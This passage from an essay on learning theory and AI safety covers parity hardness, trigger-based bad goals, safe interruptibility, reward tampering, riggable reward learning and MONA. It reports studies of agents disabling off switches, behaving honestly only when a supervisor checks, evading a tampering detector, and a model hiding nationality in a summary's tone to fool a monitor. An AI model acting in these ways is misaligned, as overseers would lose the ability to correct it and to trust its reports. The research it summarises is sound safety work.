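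To see why, suppose there are ten possible inputs and ten target functions, each of which is zero everywhere except at one input. If the training set contains that input, the learner fits the target exactly, and the learnability is 1. Otherwise the learner sees only zeros and predicts zero everywhere, so the learnability is 0. The ten learnabilities therefore add up to n, the number of training inputs. Since the prediction depends linearly on the target, the total is the same for any other complete orthogonal set of targets. Simon and colleagues describe this law as a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem, because it requires averaging over only one such set instead of all possible functions.

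The share that goes to mode i is

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

where κ is the number that makes the shares add up to n. This formula is an approximation, unlike the conservation law, but it matched experiments with kernel regression and with finite networks on artificial data and small images.

If a kernel has one mode with eigenvalue 4 and four modes with eigenvalue 1, then κ is 2 with two examples, because 4/(4 + 2) + 4 × 1/(1 + 2) = 2.

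| Examples n | κ | Learnability of the strong mode | Learnability of each weak mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.77 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Modes with small eigenvalues need more data to learn, but they can be learned with enough of it. A mode's learnability stays at zero for every sample size n only if its eigenvalue is exactly zero, in which case the kernel cannot represent that mode at all.

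A designer could try to make a bad goal harder to learn by choosing a kernel that gives it a small eigenvalue. Lowering one weak mode's eigenvalue from 1 to 0.01 reduces its learnability at n = 4 from 0.77 to about 0.16, and the total learnability of the other modes rises by the same amount. At n = 5, the mode's learnability is 1 even with the lower eigenvalue. The change also makes the opposite goal harder to learn, because a reward function and its negative are equally learnable. If f is a sum of modes with weights vᵢ, its learnability is the sum of Lᵢ·vᵢ², which doesn't depend on the signs of the weights.

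### Why the exceptions come last

In neural networks, large eigenvalues usually belong to functions that change slowly with the input, so networks tend to learn these functions first. This tendency is called spectral bias. Belrose and Pope rely on a similar idea when they argue that networks would be slow to learn sudden betrayal. But intended goals have exceptions, which are also abrupt changes.

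Suppose a delivery robot's true reward is φ₁ − 1.5·φ₂. The strong mode φ₁ is 1 if the parcel arrives and −1 if it does not, and the weak mode φ₂ is 1 if the robot breaks something on the way and −1 otherwise. A delivery with breakage then has a reward of −0.5. On average, the learner recovers each mode's weight multiplied by its learnability. With two examples, the learnabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, so the learner values this delivery at 0.67 − 0.33 × 1.5, or about +0.17, and rewards what it should penalise. With four examples, the value is about −0.22, which has the right sign but is still above the true reward.

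A little data can even be worse than none. The expected squared error on mode i is

(1 − Lᵢ)² · n / (n − ΣLⱼ²)

and with no data it is 1. If the strong eigenvalue were 10 instead of 4, a single example would raise the error on a weak mode to about 1.23, because the learner mistakes the weak mode for the strong one. Simon and colleagues suggest that their theory could supply safety research with toy problems of this kind, in which a kernel machine learns either the desired function or an undesirable "simpler" one.

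Stopping training early has much the same effect as a ridge. It keeps κ above a certain level however many examples there are. If that level is 2, the weak modes stay at or below 0.33 even with unlimited data. Training for longer removes this limit.

The kernel model fails for networks that learn features, where training changes which properties of the input the inner layers compute. A kernel and its eigenvalues stay fixed throughout training. In a network that learns features, learning one function can make a related function much easier to learn, so the eigenvalues at the start of training no longer predict how much data the second function needs. Some of the largest known gaps between kernels and networks occur for targets built from products of inputs, which are also the standard examples of functions that are computationally hard to learn.

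### Parities and the missing signal

A parity function takes d inputs, each +1 or −1, and multiplies the inputs in some hidden subset. The result is −1 if an odd number of inputs in the subset are −1, and +1 otherwise.

Very few examples are enough to identify a parity. With d = 30 there are 2³⁰ subsets, or about a billion. A wrong parity agrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so the probability that any wrong parity fits 40 random examples is at most 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a thousand. Gaussian elimination also finds the right one quickly, in roughly d³ steps, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which inputs belong to the subset.

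Gradient descent does far worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d units, wide enough to represent every parity. Performance fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than random guessing within a reasonable time.

The reason lies in what a gradient measures. With squared error, the only part of it that depends on the target h is the average of h(x)·g(x), where g(x) is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. All 2ᵈ parities are orthogonal to one another, so the squares of these averages, added up over all the parities, come to at most the average of g². For a randomly chosen parity, the variance of the gradient is therefore at most

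G² / 2ᵈ

where G² bounds the average squared size of the derivatives. At d = 30 the typical signal is no more than about G/33,000. Noise from using a finite sample of m examples shrinks only as 1/√m, so detecting the signal takes on the order of 2ᵈ examples. The bound holds for every architecture, which means that a wider or deeper network does not help.

Kernel regression has a similar problem. Let d be odd and let the target be the product of all d inputs. There are 2^(d−1) products of an odd number of inputs, and the target is the least learnable of these for any kernel that treats all directions alike. By the conservation law, their learnabilities add up to at most n, so the target's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). With d = 31, reducing the squared error to 1/4 takes more than 500 million examples.

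Learning theorists knew from the study of statistical queries that parities are hard to learn. An algorithm in this framework queries the average of some quantity over the data distribution and receives an answer with a small error, but never sees individual examples. No such algorithm can learn random parities efficiently, and this includes gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients.

These results have conditions that matter for safety. The hidden subset has to be random, because an engineer who knows it in advance can build the network around it. The theorems also assume that the learner receives only an approximate gradient, and Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that one widely cited version holds only if an adversary may choose the errors. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes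 each update from one example or a small batch. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the gradient's low variance does not prove that SGD fails, because gradients on individual examples can contain enough information to reconstruct the parity.

### Staircases and leaps

A product of inputs becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains shorter products of the same inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a quantity called the leap. When the target is written as a sum of products in some order, each product introduces some number of inputs that the earlier ones did not contain. The leap is the largest of these numbers, under the order that makes that largest number as small as possible. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 1, because each product adds one new input, while z₁z₂z₃ alone has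 leap 3.

They conjecture that for targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs, SGD on a standard network needs about

d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, with a fresh example at each step. With d = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives

| Target | Leap | Examples, kernel regression | Examples, network trained with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10¹² | 10⁴ |
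| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | 10¹² | 10² |

Kernel regression needs at least dᴰ examples, where D is the length of the longest product, and the shorter products do not help it. A network first learns z₁, which has a clear effect on the gradient. The product z₁z₂ then contains only one new input, and the network learns each longer product in the same way. In a simulation with 100 inputs and products of length 1, 5, 9 and 14, the error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next group of inputs.

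Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, and certain sums in which each product contains the previous one. The general conjecture remains unproven and allows for exceptional choices of coefficients.

The leap is informative about bad goals that depend on a trigger. Suppose a system misbehaves only when four conditions hold at once, and let zᵢ be 1 if condition i holds and −1 if it does not. The function that equals 1 when all four hold, and 0 otherwise, is

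(1 + z₁)(1 + z₂)(1 + z₃)(1 + z₄) / 16.

Multiplying this out produces every product of the four variables, including each variable on its own, so the leap is 1. Unlike a parity, a combination of a few conditions can therefore be learned by gradient descent one condition at a time, because each condition separately makes the trigger more likely. With 30 independent conditions that each hold half the time, the coefficients are about a billionth, but the trigger also occurs in only about one in a billion cases. The main obstacle is then the trigger's rarity in the data, which an attacker can overcome by deliberately inserting cases that contain it.

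### What makes hard functions learnable

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show how much the hardness depends on the network's starting point. They prove that if some algorithm can learn a family of functions from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, then SGD with one example per step can learn it almost as accurately on some polynomial-size network with suitably chosen initial weights. These initial weights do not depend on which function in the family is the target. They make the SGD updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm, using some of the network's weights as memory. SGD can learn parities on one such network, for example.

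The theorem does not extend to gradients averaged over the whole distribution, because averaging mixes the information that single examples preserve. If each update includes a little random noise, a network of polynomial size cannot learn random parities of n inputs in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, provided the step size and gradients stay within very generous limits.

Nobody trains networks with such contrived starting weights, and Abbe and colleagues exclude them from their conjecture by assuming a regular initialisation. But a proof that gradient descent cannot learn some bad goal must include an assumption of this kind. A large model that has already been trained extensively does not start from regular random weights, and it may contain parts that make a new function easy to learn. The initial weights could also slow learning, which is what people who want to obstruct harmful fine-tuning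 hope to achieve.

Supervising the intermediate steps also removes the difficulty when the initial weights are zero or ordinary random values. Kim and Suzuki break a parity of k hidden inputs into a tree of pairwise products. With k = 32, the transformer first multiplies 16 pairs of inputs, then 8 pairs of results, and so on, for 31 products in all. During training it receives the correct value of every product. When it predicts one product, it also receives the correct values of the earlier ones as input, which is called teacher forcing.

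For each product, the network only has to find the right pair. The right pair's product matches the label on all n examples, so its contributions to the gradient add up to n. A wrong pair's contributions mostly cancel, leaving something on the order of √n. Kim and Suzuki prove that with somewhat more than d² examples, a simplified one-layer transformer learns any parity in a single update. In their experiments with 64 inputs and 100,000 examples, a network trained only on final answers remained at chance. Adding labels for the intermediate steps without teacher forcing was not enough, because early errors spoiled the later steps. Training succeeded with teacher forcing, and also with a filter that switched off later steps until the earlier ones were reliable. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all inputs with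 intermediate steps, and a much less favourable one without them.

Whoever writes the intermediate labels must already know the hidden subset, so this route explains how someone could teach a hard function on purpose. Other routes need less help. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task of following paths through a graph, which its model cannot solve without writing out steps. The paper proves that reinforcement learning discovers the step-by-step method from rewards for correct final answers alone if enough of the training problems are short, but that learning becomes infeasible as the share of short problems vanishes. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain of parities on which standard reinforcement learning fails even after supervised training, because the model almost never produces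 a complete correct answer. Revealing part of the solution turns each parity of three inputs into an easier one of two.

A model can use a skill learned for one task to solve another. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer trained on an easier problem about strings can compute parity without further training, if someone repeatedly feeds its answers back into it.

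Changing the distribution of the inputs can be enough to make a parity easier to learn. The hardness theorems assume that each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, but real data are rarely so uniform. Under that assumption, a parity of ten inputs has no correlation with any single input. If each input is instead +1 with probability 0.9, the parity's covariance with each of its ten inputs is 0.8⁹ × 0.36, or about 0.05, and its covariance with every other input is zero. A learner can then find the relevant inputs one by one.

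### Are bad goals hard functions?

A random parity of k inputs has no correlation with any function that leaves out even one of those inputs, so a learner that finds 31 of 32 still predicts no better than chance. The goals that worry people, however, usually have good approximations. In the warehouse thief example, the proxy "lights off" has a correlation of 0.9 with "overseer absent", which is enough to produce most of the theft. On CoinRun's training levels, "go right" is perfectly correlated with the reward for the coin.

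The theorems are about learning a target function from examples labeled by that function, which describes training a reward model better than it describes how a model acquires a goal. If gradient descent cannot find a function even from correct labels, it is unlikely to find that function by accident, so a bad goal being this hard to learn would be some evidence that training won't produce it. But training can produce a bad goal without using labels for that goal if the goal also fits the labels for the intended one, as "go right" does.

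Difficulty of learning would protect people only if bad goals were harder to learn than good goals that use the same concepts. The concept "this action harms someone" may well be difficult to learn. A learner needs it whether the goal is to avoid harm or to cause it, so neither goal is fully available until the learner has the concept. After that, moving from one goal to the other takes only a change of sign. In terms of the leap, the second goal introduces no new inputs. Training a system on a demanding good goal therefore removes most of the difficulty of many bad ones. Some difficulty can remain, since Abbe and colleagues note that a long product may be hard to fit even after a network has found all its inputs.

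A system could be able to learn a good goal but not a bad one only if the bad goal required a hard-to-learn concept that neither the good goal nor the system's ordinary skills involve. A deceptive system, for example, has to tell training from real use. If the two differed only in a parity of many random bits, gradient descent would have great trouble learning the difference. In practice they differ in many obvious ways, and some of those differences are useful for legitimate work. A warehouse robot may need to know whether the overseer is present to ask for help.

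Where difficulty does differ, it may well favour bad goals, since many of them are simpler than the intended one.

### Hard to learn and hard to evaluate

A function can be hard to learn but easy to evaluate. Once the subset is known, a parity of k inputs takes k − 1 multiplications to compute. Conversely, a reward of 1 for every chess move after which the player can force a win takes only a short program to define, but in most positions no computer can evaluate it. A simplicity prior would give this reward function a high weight, while a speed prior would give it a very low one.

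A system can have a goal that is hard to evaluate, although the difficulty limits how well it can pursue that goal. Chess players rely on estimates of which positions are winning, and a system that wanted to control as many resources as possible a century from now could also rely on estimates. Human welfare is at least as hard to evaluate, so a limit on computing time would not affect only the harmful goal.

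Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer carry out calculations that are too long for its fixed number of layers, and further training can sometimes teach it to do the same calculations without writing the steps. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first train a transformer to write the steps and then gradually remove them from the training data. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained this way learns to compute a hidden parity directly, although learning the same network from final answers alone is computationally hard. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result for a parity of k inputs and a transformer with log₂ k layers (five layers for 32 inputs).

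The compressed version can differ from the original on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to follow simple machines, such as a counter that resets to zero at a certain number, for up to 25 steps. As the transformers absorbed more of the steps, their accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell. They had probably replaced the step-by-step calculation with shortcuts that worked on the training distribution. A system that first learned to check whether an action would harm anyone, and later learned to give the same answers without the check, could similarly lose the intended goal in situations the training data did not cover.

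## Reinforcement learning rules that ignore some incentives

A learner may have the capacity, data and computing time to acquire a bad goal and still not acquire it, because its update rule never reinforces the behavior that would serve that goal. In reinforcement learning, for example, two algorithms can receive the same rewards in the same environment and end up pursuing different objectives.

### Two update rules and a stop button

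Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outdoors than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If these interruptions lower the robot's estimate of the value of going outdoors, it may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to discourage fetching. A more capable robot might learn to disable its stop button.

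Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, differ in just the term that matters here. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the discounted score from taking action a in state s. When the action earns a reward r and leads to a state s′, they move Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a_next)

The maximum covers every action a′ available in s′, while a_next is the action that the agent actually takes there.

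Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the best action in s′ is worth 10, but an operator forces the agent to halt, which is worth 0. Q-learning adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, as if the agent were about to take its best action. Sarsa adds 0, the discounted value of halting. If the operator interrupts half of all visits to s′, Sarsa adds 4.5 on average, so a Sarsa agent benefits from disabling the stop button if doing so reduces its reward by less than 4.5. For a Q-learning agent, disabling the button reduces the reward and has no benefit.

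Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy. When a trigger occurs, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. They call an agent safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 in a way that still lets the agent's own policy become optimal for the task without interruptions. The agent then acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

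They prove that Q-learning has this property under four conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate.
- The agent's deliberate random exploration fades out, but it still tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.

The last condition is why θ is raised gradually. An agent that always had to halt in s′ would never learn what its other actions there are worth. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and the agent explores at a rate of 1/√n. The operator's signal then takes effect 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000.

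Sarsa doesn't have the property, because it can learn to avoid interruptions. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and an agent can either stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to a second state and earn 1 at every step, worth 2. In the second state, however, an operator may force an action that earns 0. If the operator does so at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including interruptions, so it learns to stay, and the operator never interrupts it. This is easy to fix by having the update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

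The theorem covers only interruptions that override the agent's actions. In the off-switch test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, the interruption instead holds the agent in place on a certain tile half the time, and pressing a button elsewhere disables it. This interruption is part of how the environment works, and the agent earns the most reward by pressing the button. Orseau and Armstrong also assume the reward function is correct. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* accordingly treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes.

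Orseau and Armstrong construct an idealised agent, too powerful for any computer to run, that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They prove that it is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, on average over time. This is a counterexample to some writers' argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They leave open whether safe interruptibility is possible for methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language models.

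### Agents that ignore a supervisor, and agents that fool one

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference between the two algorithms to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not explain the difference. They add to a Markov decision process a function that takes the agent's policy and the current state and returns the probabilities of the actions that actually occur. This function can represent interruptions, safety constraints, and physical damage to a robot.

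Q-learning looks for a table that satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the next state s′. The equation doesn't mention the modification, so its solution is the same whatever a supervisor does to the agent's actions. Sarsa needs some next action in its update, and one can choose it in two ways. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's own policy, as in the repair above, and converges to the same table as Q-learning even though it is on-policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really occurred. Its estimates take future modifications into account, but it still picks its current action as if that action will go through. Evolution strategies, which vary the whole policy and keep whatever raises the total reward, respond to modifications in every way that pays.

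Langlois and Everitt tested all four on a task with a flawed reward function. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

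| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (An honest agent, for comparison) | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

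Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found the best policy for the reward as written, which is to behave well only when the supervisor is checking. Q-learning did far worse, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably the preferable agent, because its constant attempts to exploit the flaw make the flaw obvious.

All four algorithms received the same reward function, but two of them could not learn to deceive the supervisor, however long they trained. This comes close to showing that a learning algorithm can be unable to acquire a bad goal, though the result is narrow. Q-learning still acquired the wrong goal of exploiting the flaw, even though it did not also learn to aim at getting past the supervisor.

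Ignoring modifications can also do harm. In another small environment, the agent can drink whisky for a little extra reward, but many of its later actions then become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by having the agent record the action it intended before the whisky alters that action, so that the whisky's effect counts as part of the environment. But the designer has to decide in advance which disturbances the agent should learn about and which it should ignore.

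### When an outer loop restores the incentive

The simplest way to stop an agent from acting now to set up later rewards is to set γ to 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this can fail even when the reward stays the same. They study systems that alter their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can either improve its predictions or change its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. They call the incentive to cause such changes hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist.

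Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, earning −0.5 per round, although constant cooperation would earn 0. An agent passes the test if it mostly defects, because cooperation here stands for any sacrifice of present reward to shape the future.

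A basic policy-gradient algorithm with γ = 0 almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings that trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to consistently cooperate earns 0 while its rivals earn −0.5, so it gets copied, even though each learner's own updates still push towards defection. Large populations often failed the test, especially when copying was frequent. Learners failed similarly in a prediction task, where they gave poor answers to one question because this made a later question easier.

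Q-learning with γ = 0 can fail even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last action receives the reward for defecting after a defection, −0.5, and the reward for cooperating after a cooperation, 0, far more often than the rewards for switching. While it defects, its estimate for defecting falls towards −0.5, and an older estimate for cooperating can be higher. So although Q-learning safely ignores interruptions, it does not reliably ignore the effect of its own past actions.

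Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of the learner that takes its place, so it gains no advantage in the outer loop. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in populations of ten with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

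It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article makes users more interested in its topic and can drive other users away. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner can pass such a test because it is weak.

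These results limit what a proof about an update rule can establish about the finished system, which also depends on every procedure that selects among trained systems. A team that trains ten agents with γ = 0 and releases the one with the best long-run results has added an outer loop that selects for those results.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Tampering with the feedback itself can pay off within a single step, so a short horizon does not remove it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, deal with this by asking for feedback about a different action from the one the agent takes. In state s the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out the first, a, and asks a supervisor how good the second, k, would be. If d is the feedback that reaches the agent, the update to the policy's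 parameters θ is

θ ← θ + α·d·∇log π(k | s)

where α is the step size and the gradient points in the direction that makes k more likely. Setting k = a gives the ordinary policy-gradient update.

Suppose an agent either works, which the supervisor rates 1, or tampers, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating arrives on that step. The agent currently does each half the time. Under the ordinary update, working receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupling, the extra 10 arrives on half of all steps, regardless of which action the supervisor is asked about. Questions about working therefore average 1 + 5 = 6, and questions about tampering average 0 + 5 = 5. Working is ahead by 1, as it is in the supervisor's true ratings. An amount that is the same for every question has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities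 of the actions must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together.

This argument holds only if tampering changes all ratings in a state by the same amount. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, questions about tampering would return an average rating of 5, compared with 1 for working, and the protection would fail. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering do not meet this condition.

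The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
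| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing rewards with approval and optimising one step at a time. Approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go out of their way to create opportunities to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The last 6% in the policy-gradient version equals the rate for an agent whose feedback was out of reach, so it is probably accidental.

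By contrast, an agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it by shifting both blocks a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes, whereas the detector caught a separate, already trained agent in nearly every episode.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its approval reflected the long-term value of each action. Human supervisors would have to judge that value themselves.

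### Learning a reward function while acting on it

A related problem arises when an agent learns a reward model while acting on it, because the agent's actions may affect which reward function it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent they ask recommends. A future banker will earn a reward of 10 and a future doctor a reward of 1. Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say.

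| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says banker or doctor with equal probability, independently | Can change the answer but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

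A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the environment that the agent can only discover. Formally, for a complete history h of actions and observations, and possible environments μ,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the environments and P(R | μ) is fixed before the agent acts. A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions that the agent might learn is the same whatever policy it follows, from any point onwards. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since an agent cannot expect in advance to shift its own beliefs about a fact in a particular direction.

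The second row of the table is unriggable because each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor. It is still influenceable, because if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer. Asking the mother makes banker certainly right and asking the father makes doctor certainly right, and no fixed fact about that world could make both true.

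A riggable process can lead to choices that are bad by every standard under consideration. In the third row, if asking the mother lowers the reward by 2, then asking the father is better by 2 whichever career is right. But a child who maximises the reward it will end up with asks the mother, because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than 1.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent normally receives a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its side loses. Each function has a one-half chance of applying whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

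Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. An uninfluenceable process protects only against manipulation of what the agent learns. If P(R | μ) assigns the wrong reward function to the real world, the agent will still learn that function.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply several of these ideas to language models in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They address multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work together. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward, which fails if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad.

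In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely in proportion to all the discounted rewards that follow it. MONA uses only the reward for the action itself, which has two parts:

r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. A short horizon alone would leave the agent unable to plan, so the overseer uses approval to reward the steps of plans it understands.

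Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9. The program will pass 60% of thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, earning a further 0.6 or 1. Ordinary training reinforces trivial tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough ones. MONA rewards the choice of tests with 0.9 in either case and uses the later reward only to train how the model writes programs.

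Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something that training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later state and reward, while in MONA they stop at the current step. MONA's paths still run through the overseer's current approval, so the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking.

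The first of three experiments uses the test-writing task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. Over ten training runs, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards by writing correct but overly simple tests, and their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Agents trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the task, and they suspect that the prompt affected what it explored.

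In the second task, the same model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's score stayed at roughly the best level possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its decisions.

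The third environment is a small grid where the agent should push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first uses one block to obstruct the camera's view, it can push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimises. With good approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead behaved as intended, and longer horizons made it more likely to obstruct the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

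MONA depends on the approval not using actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision on a rewritten application, and the approval was based on a score of the result. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, where the copy would respond to it. Basing approval on a prediction market could cause the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that the incentive could also return if a developer compared several MONA agents by their final results and kept the best one.

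A drawback of MONA is that its agents do not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. For example, MONA would probably not have learned the move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder and later admired. The loss in performance depends on the overseer. If approval equals the true long-term value of each action, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value of taking the action and then continuing as some expert would, MONA does at least as well as that expert. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough to manage by monitoring and patching.

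MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could read the tests and write a program that just prints the expected answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes harder as agents become able to do more in a single step.

### Goals that the training signal did not create

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but guarantees nothing about the policy. An agent that optimises only one step ahead can still carry out the first half of a reward hack because that half happens to earn approval, and then complete the rest one step at a time. They also give a small decision problem in which optimising one step ahead earns 91 and optimising two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon does not always earn more reward.

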